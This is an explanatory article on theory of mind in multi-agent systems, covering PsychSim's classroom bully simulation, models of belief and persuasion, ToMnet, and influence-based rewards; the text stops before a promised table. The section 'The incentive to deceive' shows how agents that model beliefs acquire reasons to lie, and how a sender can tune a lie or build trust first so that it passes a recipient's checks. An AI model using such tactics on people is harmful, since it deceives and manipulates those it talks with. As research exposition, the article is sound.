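# Theory of mind in multi-agent systems: simulating influence, generating stories and training people

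## What it means for one agent to model another's mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to explain, predict or change their behaviour. People use it when they choose a present or keep a surprise secret. For several decades, computer scientists have tried to give something like it to artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions or messages to pursue goals. It matters most in multi-agent systems, where several agents act in the same environment and each one's success depends on what the others do.

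The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who wanted to know whether a chimpanzee attributes purposes and knowledge to a human being. They called this ability a "theory" because we can only infer beliefs and intentions, not observe them directly, and because we can use those inferences to make predictions, as we do with a scientific theory.

### Sally's marble

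The best-known test of theory of mind is a short scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Children are asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally holds the false belief that the marble is still there. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran the test in 1985, adapting an earlier puppet story by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, and 23 of the 27 typically developing children they tested answered correctly.

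Children manage this by about age four, according to Leslie (1994), while younger ones tend to point to the box. *Non-linearities in Theory-of-Mind Development* attributes the error to the child's own knowledge of where the object really is, which a typical three-year-old cannot set aside. That is why the test needs a false belief. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could say "the basket" by reporting where the marble was, without thinking about Sally.

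A short program can pass the same test. It keeps one record of the world and another of what Sally believes, and it updates Sally's record only for events she is there to perceive. Both records initially place the marble in the basket. When Anne moves the marble while Sally is away, only the record of the world changes. The program then combines Sally's record with her goal of getting the marble and predicts that she will go to the basket.

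So little code is enough because the programmer has already done the hard part by deciding which facts count, what Sally can perceive and what she wants. With an unfamiliar agent, the program has to infer these from behaviour. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of methods for doing this, defines a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the observed interaction history and predicts some property of the agent: its next action, its goals, its beliefs, or a broad class of behaviour such as "aggressive". If the property is the next action, the model estimates P(a | H), the probability that the agent takes action a after history H.

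Sally is easy to model because she wants one thing and behaves predictably. Other agents choose at random, make mistakes, or change their behaviour because they are modelling the agent that is modelling them. Modelling another agent can also take a lot of computation. Even if that agent is only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, learning the rules from its behaviour is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

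*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) recounts a long disagreement among psychologists about how people understand other minds. According to theory-theory, a person holds something like a body of general knowledge about minds and reasons from it. According to simulation theory, a person imagines having the other person's beliefs and desires and uses their own mind to work out what they would do. Designers can copy either approach, by writing rules about how agents think or by feeding another agent's beliefs and goals into the program's own decision procedure. The second method works well only to the extent that the other agent makes decisions in the same way, which is a fair assumption if both are copies of the same program but risky if the other agent is a person.

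### Beliefs, goals, intentions, and beliefs about beliefs

A belief is something an agent takes to be true, whether or not it is. A goal is a state of the world that the agent wants to bring about. Many systems replace goals with a reward (or utility), a number that measures how good each state is for the agent. An intention is a course of action that the agent has committed to, given its beliefs and goals. Sally believes the marble is in the basket and her goal is to hold it, so she intends to go to the basket.

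da Silva, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a notation that makes these states easy to handle in software. `Bel_alice(stressed(pietro))`, with a certainty of 0.8 attached, means that Alice is 80% sure that Pietro is stressed. `Des_alice(take_day_off(pietro))` means that she wants him to take the day off. Their agents fill in such entries from messages. If an agent receives a statement, it records that the sender believes it; if it receives a request, it records that the sender wants the thing requested. The certainty is there because senders are not always honest, and because software that interprets human speech can get it wrong.

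A belief can be about another belief. Nesting depth is the number of layers of "A believes that B believes" that a model holds. The marble story reaches a depth of three if Sally stands outside the window and watches instead of going for a walk.

| Depth | What has happened | The belief that results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sally sees Anne put the marble in the box. | Sally believes the marble is in the box. |
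| 1 | Anne has not noticed Sally. | Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. |
| 2 | Sally can tell that Anne has not noticed. | Sally believes that Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. |
| 3 | Anne later finds fresh footprints under the window and keeps quiet. | Anne believes that Sally believes that Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. |

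Each added layer lets an agent act in a new way. With a depth of one, Anne can look forward to Sally's puzzled face at the basket. With a depth of two, Sally can go to the basket and fake the puzzled face. With a depth of three, Anne can recognise the fake and play along. The footprints also change which beliefs further up the table are true. Anne no longer thinks that Sally is fooled, so Sally is now wrong about what Anne thinks.

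Mental states can be nested, as in Premack and Woodruff's example, "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win." They put the comfortable limit for people at about four levels. A program can go deeper, but each level adds a model inside another model and requires more computation, so designers usually set a fixed maximum depth.

### Predicting, explaining and changing what others do

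Someone can answer the question about Sally correctly without attributing a belief to anybody, just by learning the behavioural rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Premack and Woodruff, who coined the term "theory of mind", raised a similar doubt about their own experiment. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man trying to reach some bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. They thought she had understood what the man wanted, but conceded that she might merely have been completing a familiar sequence.

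Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, give an example in which such rules fail. Harold likes to buy lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it this morning in the north lot, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north using only a rule learned from watching him. Suppose, though, that she wants him to find the truck. She may have noticed that whenever Harold uses the south door he ends up in the south lot. But if she sends him out by the south door, he will walk round the building to the north lot, because he still believes the truck is there. She needs to get him to look out of the south window instead, so that he sees the truck. To work this out, Grace needs a causal model of how seeing produces belief and how belief and desire together produce action.

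Explanation lies between the two. Cuzzolin regards it as the main thing that separates a machine theory of mind from pattern recognition: software that forecasts a pedestrian's path cannot give the reason for it. One way to compute an explanation is to run a planner backwards. A planner takes beliefs and desires and produces actions. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, start from a person's movements and ask which beliefs and desires would have made a rational planner move that way. The calculation follows Bayes' rule:

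P(beliefs, desires | movements) ∝ P(movements | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The first factor on the right comes from the planner, and the second is how plausible the mental states were to begin with. If Sally walks straight to Anne's box, the best explanations are that she saw the marble move or that she wants something else in the box, and the rule weights each by how likely it was beforehand.

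The argument from Grace and Harold is about what planning requires, but people can also influence others without planning. Ho and colleagues point out that Grace might fall into using a certain turn of phrase because Harold smiles when he hears it. This habit changes his mood but involves no model of his mind. Success at influencing people is therefore weak evidence that the influencer models them, and the same difficulty applies to persuasive software. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "planning theory of mind" for the deliberate kind, in which an agent finds out what someone knows and wants and plans a change accordingly.

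Persuading someone requires a model of their beliefs and preferences. Suppose a program must get a commuter, Marta, to take the train. A purely predictive model can correctly forecast that she will drive tomorrow, but that doesn't help the program change her choice. The persuader (the agent that tries to change a belief or choice) has to find out why Marta, its target, drives. A timetable may be enough if she thinks the train takes an hour when it takes thirty minutes, but it won't help if she hates crowds.

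A story generator controls its characters, so it hardly needs to predict what they will do, but readers expect a reason for everything the characters do. Suppose the plot requires a guard to let a thief into a vault. If the thief first puts on an inspector's uniform, the guard's false belief that the thief is an inspector explains why the guard opens the door. The thief's behaviour also makes sense, because the thief chose the uniform to create that belief.

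The designers of a training simulation cannot foresee everything a trainee will say. For example, a nurse practising a difficult talk with a simulated patient may say something that sounds like blame. The patient should take offence, then soften if the nurse corrects the impression, so the software has to work out how each remark changes what the patient believes. Afterwards the nurse will want to know why the patient stopped cooperating, and software that only predicts his behaviour cannot explain that.

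### Explicit models and language models

Two families of systems model other agents' minds. In the older one, designers write beliefs and goals down as separate pieces of data, and a general procedure turns them into actions. This family includes belief-desire-intention systems, which have their own programming languages, and PsychSim, a simulation tool whose agents choose actions by calculating rewards. Anyone can open such a model and check it. In a system that da Silva and colleagues built to detect stress at work, for example, software assistants pool what colleagues believe about one another. If n₊ agents believe that Jane is stressed and n₋ do not, the pooled certainty is δ + (1 − δ) × κ × (n₊ − n₋)/(n₊ + n₋), where δ is the sum of the supporters' certainties divided by the total number of agents, and κ sets how much agreement counts. If three colleagues are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 sure and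 κ is 0.5, the result is 0.85. Adding one dissenter lowers it to about 0.64, and a reader can trace exactly why. The drawback is that designers must decide beforehand which states to represent, and this system covers stress but not grief or boredom.

Most of the research on theory of mind in multi-agent systems up to 2022 belongs to this family. *Applying Theory of Mind to Multi-agent Systems* (Rocha, da Silva and colleagues, 2023) selected 60 papers, published between 2002 and 2022, from 698 database records. In most of them, agents model other software agents rather than human users. About 65% use a formal representation, such as a logic of knowledge and belief or a probabilistic model. Many offer definitions and proofs without a specific application. Among the papers with an application, the most common are games, interaction between people and agents, and social simulation, and others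 include negotiation, deception, teaching and personal assistants. The collection includes PsychSim, story generators and a simulator for fighter pilots.

Some of the papers found that agents with a theory of mind do better than agents without one, but the evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Tests often took place in small artificial settings, more than half of the papers mention no difficulties, and most report no limitations. Rocha and colleagues also searched for the phrase "theory of mind", so they missed a lot of research on modelling opponents in poker or robot soccer that goes by other names. Their collection ends just before most of the work on language-model agents appeared.

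The newer family of systems builds its agents on language models, which are neural networks trained on text to produce text. A designer gives the model a role, a goal and a record of the conversation, and the model writes the agent's next message or action. No one has to list the relevant facts in advance, so the agent can respond to grief or boredom as readily as to stress. But the system usually has no entry stating what the agent thinks the other side believes. Whatever the network has learned about minds is spread over its numerical parameters. A designer can ask the model what Sally thinks and usually get a good answer, but the same information may not shape what the agent does next.

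Models vary widely in how well they do this. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, gave pairs of language-model agents a profession each and a shared list of four words, and asked them to pick the same word without communicating. When only one player learned the other's profession, the sensible choice for both was the word that fit the uninformed player's profession, since that was the only profession both knew. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 14 models, made that choice nearly every time. Most of the others did so in 20 to 30% of games, typically because the informed player chose as if its partner had the same information, much as a three-year-old points to the box. Most of these were small models, so size may account for much of the gap. When neither player knew the other's profession, the sensible choice was a common word unrelated to either profession,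 and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled to choose it unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

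## How simulated agents predict one another and decide what to believe

Most of the language models in the word game chose as if their partner knew what they knew. In PsychSim, a simulation tool that researchers at the University of Southern California have developed since 2000, each agent instead stores a separate model of every other agent, including that agent's beliefs and goals. Researchers call such agents recursive because a model of an agent contains further models of agents. Marsella, Pynadath and Read illustrated the system in *PsychSim* (2004) with a school classroom that has a bully, a victim, onlookers who laugh at the victim, and a teacher who tries to keep order.

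Gurney, Marsella and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind*, list what an agent needs to reason about other minds. It must infer beliefs about others from what it observes, use those beliefs to predict behaviour, and handle beliefs about beliefs. PsychSim does nearly all of this with one calculation, an estimate of how good an action is for whoever takes it. An agent uses that estimate to choose its own actions, predict other agents' actions, and judge whether someone is telling it the truth.

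### State, goals and reward

PsychSim represents a situation as a list of numbers called the state vector. Each number represents one feature of the world, such as `power(bully)`, and lies between −1 and 1 by default. Some features describe relationships, such as `trust(bully, teacher)`, which is how far the bully trusts what the teacher tells him, and `support(onlookers, bully)`, which is how strongly the onlookers back the bully. These relationships have a direction, so in an example from the software's documentation, *PsychSim* (2022), the imaginary country of Freedonia trusts Sylvania at 0.25 while Sylvania trusts Freedonia at 0.75.

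An agent's goals are a second list of numbers, which says how much the agent cares about each feature. A positive weight means that it wants the feature to be high, and a negative weight that it wants the feature to be low. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the reward:

reward = g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + gₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the features and g₁ to gₙ are the weights. Marsella and colleagues gave their bully four goals: more power for himself, less for the victim, less for the teacher, and as much laughter at the victim as possible. Laughter is an action, so the bully earns a reward each time it happens.

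Suppose the weights are 0.4 for the bully's own power, −0.3 for the victim's, −0.1 for the teacher's and 0.2 for each laugh. At the start, the bully's power is 0.2, the victim's is 0.1, the teacher's is 0.5 and nobody is laughing, so the bully's reward is 0.08 − 0.03 − 0.05 = 0. After an attack, the bully's power is 0.4, the victim's is −0.3 and the onlookers laugh once. The reward rises to 0.16 + 0.09 − 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.40. Without the laugh, it would have risen to 0.20.

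Changing the weights produces a different bully. With weights of 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.7, an attack that gets a laugh raises the reward by 0.76, and one met with silence raises it by only 0.06. Marsella and colleagues call this bully attention-seeking. They get a sadistic one by putting most of the weight on reducing the victim's power.

### Choosing when the facts are hidden

The bully cannot see the true state vector and has only his own version of it, which may be wrong. He may think the teacher is weak when she is not. His version also contains a model of each other person in the room, with that person's state, beliefs, goals and way of choosing actions. Because these models include beliefs, beliefs can be nested. For example, the teacher's model of the bully may include his belief that she is weak.

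The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which extends the simpler Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, so the agent does not need to remember how it got there. For example, in a board game with dice, a player who can see the board knows everything relevant to the next move.

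"Partially observable" means that the agent cannot see the full state of the world, so it uses clues to estimate how probable each possible state is. It then chooses the action that does best on average across those possibilities. Suppose the bully thinks the teacher is equally likely to be strict or lenient, and that a strict teacher scolds a teasing pupil 80% of the time and a lenient one 20% of the time. If he teases someone and she scolds him, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she is strict from 0.5 to 0.8. If an attack is worth −0.3 to him under a strict teacher and 0.5 under a lenient one, its expected value falls from 0.1 before the scolding to −0.14 after it. His new estimate of her strictness gives him a reason to leave the victim alone, even without punishment.

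A classroom is harder than this because the hidden facts include what other agents think. The teacher's strictness may depend on what she thinks of the bully, which depends on what she thinks he thinks of her. The 2004 version of PsychSim gave each agent a single estimate for each feature, but current versions can represent a belief as a probability distribution, as in the example.

### Looking ahead

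To choose an action, an agent imagines taking it and follows the consequences. The bully predicts how an attack would change everyone's power. He then consults his model of the onlookers to see whether they would laugh, and his model of the teacher to see whether she would punish him. At each step he calculates his reward, and the value of the action is the total:

V(a) = R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(s_N+1)

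R is the agent's own reward, s₁ is the state it expects immediately after action a, and the remaining terms cover the next N steps. The agent calculates this value for every available action, including doing nothing, and takes the action with the highest value. In the version used in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023), rewards further in the future count for less.

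Gurney and colleagues explain that a PsychSim agent predicts others by applying its own planning procedure to the goals and beliefs it attributes to them, much as simulation theory says people do. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly describes PsychSim agents as using policies both to choose their own actions and to interpret the actions of others. These predictions can fail if the agent attributes the wrong goals or beliefs.

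### Shortcuts that make it affordable

Full lookahead takes a lot of computation. If four agents each choose among five actions in each of three rounds, they make twelve moves in total, which gives 5¹², or about 244 million, possible sequences. The computation grows further if the bully has to imagine the teacher planning, while she imagines him planning, and so on.

A simulation's designer can limit this by capping the nesting depth. With a cap of two, the bully can have a belief about what the teacher believes he believes, but nothing deeper. Such a cap probably reduces realism only a little, since people in experimental games seldom reason much beyond two steps, according to Gurney and colleagues.

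The search shrinks more when agents assume that others hardly plan at all. Every agent in the 2004 classroom chooses its actions by lookahead, but believes that the others mostly follow fixed rules, such as "if a pupil hits another pupil, punish him". Once the bully knows this rule, he can predict the teacher's response without searching for it. In the example with four agents, he has to search over only his own three moves, which leaves 5³ = 125 sequences, about two million times fewer.

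This means every agent is wrong about every other. The bully thinks the teacher follows rules, when she is actually working out what each punishment would achieve. Marsella and colleagues defend the assumption partly for speed and partly because people also think less deeply about others' decisions than about their own. The second argument is reasonable for a playground quarrel but weaker for a negotiation between professionals, who are paid to think about what the other side is planning.

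An agent's models of other people also start out as stereotypes. The designers wrote a few: a selfish agent mainly wants more wealth for itself, an altruistic one wants to help the weak, and a dominance-seeking one wants more power than its rivals. An agent picks the stereotype that best fits what it has seen. Gurney and colleagues describe later agents that can begin with a few simple models and add new ones when none explains what somebody does.

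A simplified model will sometimes predict the wrong action, and an agent that trusted it completely would have to throw it out after a single surprise. PsychSim therefore usually assumes that others choose by a softmax rule, under which better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible:

P(a) ∝ exp(λV(a))

The number λ sets how reliably the other agent picks the best option. Suppose punishing is worth 0.3 to the teacher and ignoring the attack is worth 0.1. If λ is 5, the bully expects her to punish him about 73% of the time. When she does nothing, he becomes less sure of his model of her but keeps it.

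Designers sometimes script an agent's behaviour directly instead of having the agent plan. Gurney and colleagues give the example of buying sweets in a corner shop. The customer does not have to reason about whether the shopkeeper wants money, because both of them know the routine. Running a scripted routine takes little computation, but designers have to write one for every kind of encounter.

*Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) works out how many models of another person an agent needs, using the bully's view of the teacher as its example. It describes a teacher by how much she cares about the bully, the onlooker and the victim, using three weights that add up to 1. Weights in steps of 0.1 give 66 possible teachers, and steps of 0.01 give 5,151. The teacher can respond in seven ways, from doing nothing to punishing the whole class. A punishment policy sets one response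 for each of the four combinations of what the bully and the onlooker might do, so there are 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies.

The bully only has to distinguish between teachers who would treat him differently. Pynadath and Marsella had the software work out the best policy for each of the 66 teachers and keep one model for each distinct policy. They repeated this for 66 types of bully. Eight types needed four models of the teacher, and the other 58 needed five. Across all 4,356 pairings of a bully with a teacher, only eight of the 2,401 policies came up. Most of the rest make no sense for any teacher. For example, punishing a bully only when he behaves well is pointless, because no bully wants to be punished.

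Finding redundant models takes computation of its own, because the software has to solve every candidate model before it can tell which ones are redundant. Judging models by behaviour alone can also miss differences that matter to the agent. A teacher, for example, may prefer being liked to being feared, even if her pupils obey her equally well either way. For such cases, Pynadath and Marsella merge two models only if mistaking one for the other would not reduce the agent's reward. A looser version of the method allows a small loss of reward so that more models can be merged.

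### Whether to believe a message

Agents in PsychSim can talk as well as act. A message has a sender, one or more recipients, a subject, some content and possibly overhearers. For example, the teacher might tell the bully that the principal will punish violence. Messages can also be about what an agent thinks or wants, such as "the bully wants to increase his power". The recipient must decide whether to change its beliefs.

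Marsella and colleagues drew on social psychology research on persuasion to choose the factors an agent weighs when deciding whether to believe a message. One factor is whether the message is consistent with the past. The recipient replays everything it has seen so far, once assuming the message is true and once using its current beliefs. Each time, it adds up how much the observed actions would have been worth to those who took them. If the total is higher when the message is assumed true, the actions make more sense that way, which counts in favour of believing the message.

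Pynadath and Marsella, in *Modeling the Role of Theory of Mind in Social Interaction and Influence*, illustrate this with an Iraqi soldier. The coalition fighting his country sends him a message claiming that Saddam Hussein cares more about himself than about the Iraqi people. Any selfish act he remembers fits the message, and any generous act counts against it.

The 2004 test is flawed, though, because it adds up the value of each action and ignores the value of the alternatives. If an action is valuable under the new belief but another would have been far more valuable, the action is poor evidence for that belief. Later agents avoid this problem by considering how likely the observed behaviour would be under each explanation.

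The recipient also considers its own interests. It compares the future it would expect if the message were true with the future it expects now, and leans towards whichever is better for it. The designers included this wishful thinking because people think this way too. The soldier does not want to hear that his leader is selfish or that his family is struggling without him, so he resists both claims.

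The soldier also considers the sender's interest. If the soldier deserts and goes home, the Iraqi army is weaker and the coalition is closer to winning, so the coalition would gain from being believed. This makes the soldier more suspicious.

The last two ingredients are trust and support. The recipient's trust in a sender rises each time it accepts one of the sender's messages and falls each time it rejects one. Its support for the sender rises when the sender helps it and falls when the sender harms it.

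The recipient multiplies each of the five values by a weight and adds up the results. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a positive value counts toward accepting the message, and the soldier accepts it if the total is above zero. Whoever sets up a simulation chooses the weights.

| What the soldier considers | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the message fit what I have seen? | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.210 |
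| Is it good news for me? | 0.25 | −0.8 | −0.200 |
| Does the sender gain if I believe it? | 0.15 | −0.2 | −0.030 |
| Do I trust the sender? | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Has the sender treated me well? | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.040 |
| Total | | | 0.095 |

The soldier narrowly accepts the message. If his trust in the sender were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the total would be −0.055 and he would reject it. Trust can decide the outcome because the first three rows almost cancel out and sum to −0.02. If the message had fitted his memories perfectly, with a value of 1, he would have believed it even from a sender he distrusted. Marsella and colleagues intended trust and support to work as tie-breakers. They point out that the rule roughly matches the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion which holds that people think hard about messages that matter to them and otherwise go by things like whether they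 like the speaker.

Under the trust rule, a sender gains trust by being believed, whether or not the message is true. A sender who tells plausible lies becomes more trusted with each one. A sender who reports an unwelcome truth may be disbelieved and lose trust, which makes the next truth harder to get across. Real people often behave this way too, so the rule may suit a model of human gullibility, but it would be a poor rule for software that has to find out what is true.

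### Threatening the bully, threatening the class

The classroom simulation draws on research into why children are aggressive. Some children readily assume that others mean to hurt them, and they tend to lash out in anger. Others have learned that aggression gets them what they want. Children who bully without being victims themselves tend to expect aggression to work, but they do not readily assume that others are hostile.

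PsychSim can represent both tendencies. An agent that assumes hostility readily adopts negative models of other people, for example that a classmate's goal is to weaken it. An agent expects to gain from aggression when its lookahead calculates a high value for attacking. The bully in the experiment had this second tendency. Marsella and colleagues varied how much he cared about power compared with popularity, and had the teacher threaten punishment.

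| What the bully wants | Whom the teacher threatens to punish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power and popularity equally | The bully | He carries on, because he expects the gain in popularity to outweigh the punishment. |
| Power and popularity equally | The whole class | He stops, because he expects violence to make him unpopular. |
| Power more than popularity | The whole class | He carries on, because he no longer cares what the class thinks of him. |

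The threat to punish the whole class for the bully's violence works through his theory of mind. His own punishment stays the same, but his classmates would also suffer, which gives them a reason to turn against him. The threat deters him only if he predicts this reaction and minds it.

A small calculation with made-up numbers reproduces the pattern. Suppose an attack is worth 0.5 in power, and punishment reduces that to 0.2. Laughter from the class raises the bully's popularity by 0.4, while anger lowers it by 0.4. Doing nothing is worth zero. A bully who weights the two goals equally values an attack at (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.30 if he alone faces punishment, and at (0.2 − 0.4)/2 = −0.10 if the whole class does. A bully who puts 90% of the weight on power still values it at 0.14 when the whole class faces punishment.

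The bullies' choices also depend on how severe the punishment is. If punishment reduced his power by 0.6 instead of 0.3, the power-seeking bully would value an attack at −0.05 and stop, even if the teacher threatened only him. The bully who cares equally about both goals would value an attack at 0.15 and carry on for the sake of the laughter. Marsella and colleagues held such factors constant, including how much stronger the bully was than his victim and how credible the teacher's threats were, and described their result as one of many possible outcomes.

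The experiment explores a model of a classroom. No children took part, and the designers decided what the bully wanted and how his classmates would react. A PsychSim user can even specify that the bully should attack first and that the teacher should then threaten him, and the software will find settings that produce those events. So a simulation that behaves as its author expected may show only that the author set it up that way. All the 2004 agents also knew exactly how each action would affect the world, whereas a real bully may badly misjudge what a fight will do for his standing.

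Such a simulation can still be useful for checking an argument. Someone who thinks that collective punishment deters bullies has to assume that bullies care what their classmates think of them, and the simulation makes that assumption explicit. A researcher could then find out how many bullies do care. The bully's calculation leaves out the separate question of whether it is fair to punish a whole class for what one pupil did.

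### The incentive to deceive

An agent chooses what to say the same way it chooses what to do. Before sending a message, the teacher can use her model of the bully to predict whether he would believe it, what he would do next, and how good the result would be for her. Whether the message is true plays no part in this calculation, so she sends a false message if she expects him to believe it and expects a better result than she would get from the truth or silence.

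Suppose the teacher tells the bully that the principal will punish him, though the principal has no intention of punishing anyone. She does this because she predicts that the bully will believe her and stop. Her incentive to lie comes from combining a model of what someone else believes, the ability to change those beliefs, and a reward that depends on what that person does, so nobody has to program her to lie. Pynadath and Marsella list this among the uses of theory of mind in PsychSim, where agents can "communicate, distort, hide information to influence others".

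The incentive is strongest when the two sides want different things. If the listener reasons well and shares the agent's goals, the agent usually does best by telling the truth, since better information leads the listener to choices that are better for both.

The recipient's checks offer some protection against lies, since a lie has to fit what the recipient remembers and an obvious motive counts against it. But a sender who knows how the recipient weighs messages can look for a lie that passes. The soldier in the earlier example rejected the message once his trust had fallen to −0.5, mostly because the news was bad. If the sender replaces it with a claim that is neutral for the soldier and all else stays the same, the value for the soldier's own interest rises from −0.8 to 0 and the total from −0.055 to 0.145, so he believes the message even though he distrusts the sender. The sender could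 also build trust with a few pleasant messages before lying.

PsychSim allows goals about actions as well as states, so designers can discourage a teacher agent from lying by giving her the goal of sending as few false messages as possible. With a moderate weight on that goal, she will lie only when a lot is at stake, and with a large enough weight she will not lie at all. The goal covers only what she knows to be false, so she may still pass on her own mistakes. She can also mislead by choosing which truths to mention, unless the designers penalise that as well.

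Marsella and colleagues suggested an extension that would strengthen the incentive to bluff. Agents in the 2004 version had goals about the actual state of the world, but the designers could easily have added goals about beliefs. For example, a bully might want to seem powerful whether or not he is, and a successful bluff would achieve that goal directly.

### What PsychSim is used for now

PsychSim is free, open-source software now used well beyond the classroom. In *PsychSim*, the USC Institute for Creative Technologies lists simulations of how a city's population responds to a hurricane or a terrorist attack, and of people and machines working together in search and rescue. PsychSim also runs characters in several training games and underlies Thespian, a system for interactive drama. The US military has been an important customer. Pynadath and Marsella describe a version that is meant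 to show analysts of psychological operations a range of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction.

Some researchers use the software in reverse, to infer people's goals from their behaviour. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* takes records of a team's behaviour and searches for the goal weights that best explain every member's actions. This is difficult because each member's actions depend on what they expected from the others, so the method has to estimate their models of one another as well as their goals.

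The same kind of inference is now used in computer security. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, built a PsychSim agent that estimates which of five biases is shaping a human hacker's choices. One is the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of the effort already put into it. The agent has five models of a hacker, one for each bias. A language model first turns security alerts into a list of the techniques the hacker has tried, and the agent then uses this list to update its belief in each model.

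For the sunk-cost fallacy, the model assumes that a hacker keeps attacking a computer as long as

expected reward ≥ −λ × sunk cost

where λ measures the strength of the bias. With λ at zero, the hacker gives up as soon as the expected reward turns negative. With a larger λ, the hacker puts up with a bigger expected loss, and the more effort has already gone into the attack, the bigger that loss can be. A hacker who keeps going when the future looks bad therefore gives the bias away.

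These estimates can overstate a hacker's bias. The five probabilities always add up to 1 when the agent passes them on, so an unbiased hacker would still appear biased. The test for availability bias, the tendency to choose whatever comes to mind most easily, looks for attacks on accounts with names like "admin". But Beltz and colleagues acknowledge that attacking those accounts is often rational, because administrators' accounts tend to have such names.

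The team also ran an experiment in which 61 people with hacking skills tried to steal data from a simulated company network. For 41 of them, the network contained traps that played on the biases, such as fake administrator accounts and a note offering a quick but risky way in. These participants didn't get as far into the network as the other 20 (p = 0.0495) and spent a smaller share of their commands on the route that led to the data (p = 0.003). The first result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the groups took part months apart. The results also don't show that PsychSim can outwit a hacker, because people designed and placed the traps beforehand. Beltz and colleagues plan to let the agent simulate how a particular hacker would respond to different deceptions and then choose one, which is the same calculation that gives the teacher her reason to lie.

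## Agents that learn to influence other agents

In the hacker study, researchers wrote five models of a hacker in advance, and the software only had to identify which one fitted. An agent can also learn a model of others by watching what they do, then use it to influence them. This doesn't require human language, and most of the agents described below influence one another through their moves in simple games.

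### Learning to predict by watching

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind showed that a neural network could learn a model of other agents from behaviour alone. Their network, ToMnet, is given records of simulated agents moving around a grid and picking up objects, but not the agents' goals or the programs that control them.

ToMnet has three parts. The character net condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that captures what kind of agent it is. The mental state net does the same for the current episode, to capture what the agent is doing now. The prediction net combines both lists with the current layout of the grid and outputs probabilities for the agent's next step and for the objects it will pick up.

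Because ToMnet trains on many different agents, it learns both what agents generally do and how quickly to revise that expectation for a new one. In the simplest experiment, each agent had fixed probabilities of moving up, down, left or right or staying put. In one population, nearly every agent strongly preferred a single action, while in another most agents used a mix of actions. If a new agent steps left once, Bayes' rule raises the predicted chance that it steps left again from 20% to about 96% in the first population, but only to 25% in the second. After training on 1,000 agents from a population, ToMnet came close to the Bayesian predictions, although nobody had programmed the rule into it.

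In later experiments, the agents saw only part of the grid and could be wrong about where things were. ToMnet learned to predict that they would act on their outdated beliefs, and it passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, though no one had programmed in what the agents could see or what they wanted.

Each grid contained only one agent, so ToMnet never had to model an agent that was modelling another agent. ToMnet also only observed, but later researchers gave the same design to agents that act. *ToMCAT* (2025), for example, builds a ToMnet into members of a cooperating team to predict their teammates.

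### Paying an agent for its influence

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, making actions more likely if they lead to reward. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) added a second reward, which an agent earns by changing what other agents do. After each action, the agent works out how the others would probably have behaved if it had acted differently, and the reward increases with the difference between that and how they respond to the action it took.

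For an agent k and another agent j, the influence of k's action is

influence = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ) × ln[p(aⱼ | aₖ) / p(aⱼ)]

The sum runs over j's possible actions. p(aⱼ | aₖ) is the probability of each action given what k actually did, and p(aⱼ) is its average probability over all the actions k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. With several other agents, k adds up its influence on all of them. k's total reward is α times the reward from the game plus β times the influence, where the designer chooses α and β.

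Suppose k goes north half the time and stays put half the time. If k goes north, j follows with probability 0.9 and stays behind with probability 0.1. If k stays put, those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. On average they are 0.6 and 0.4, so going north has an influence of

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23 nats

Staying put earns k about 0.18 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). The average over k's two actions, about 0.21 nats, is the mutual information between the agents' actions, which measures how much you can learn about one agent's action from the other's. An agent that always does the same thing earns no influence reward, because its actual behaviour is the same as its average.

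Jaques and colleagues tested the idea in two games, each with five agents that earn a point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so picking too many depletes the orchard. The table gives the group's collective reward at the end of training.

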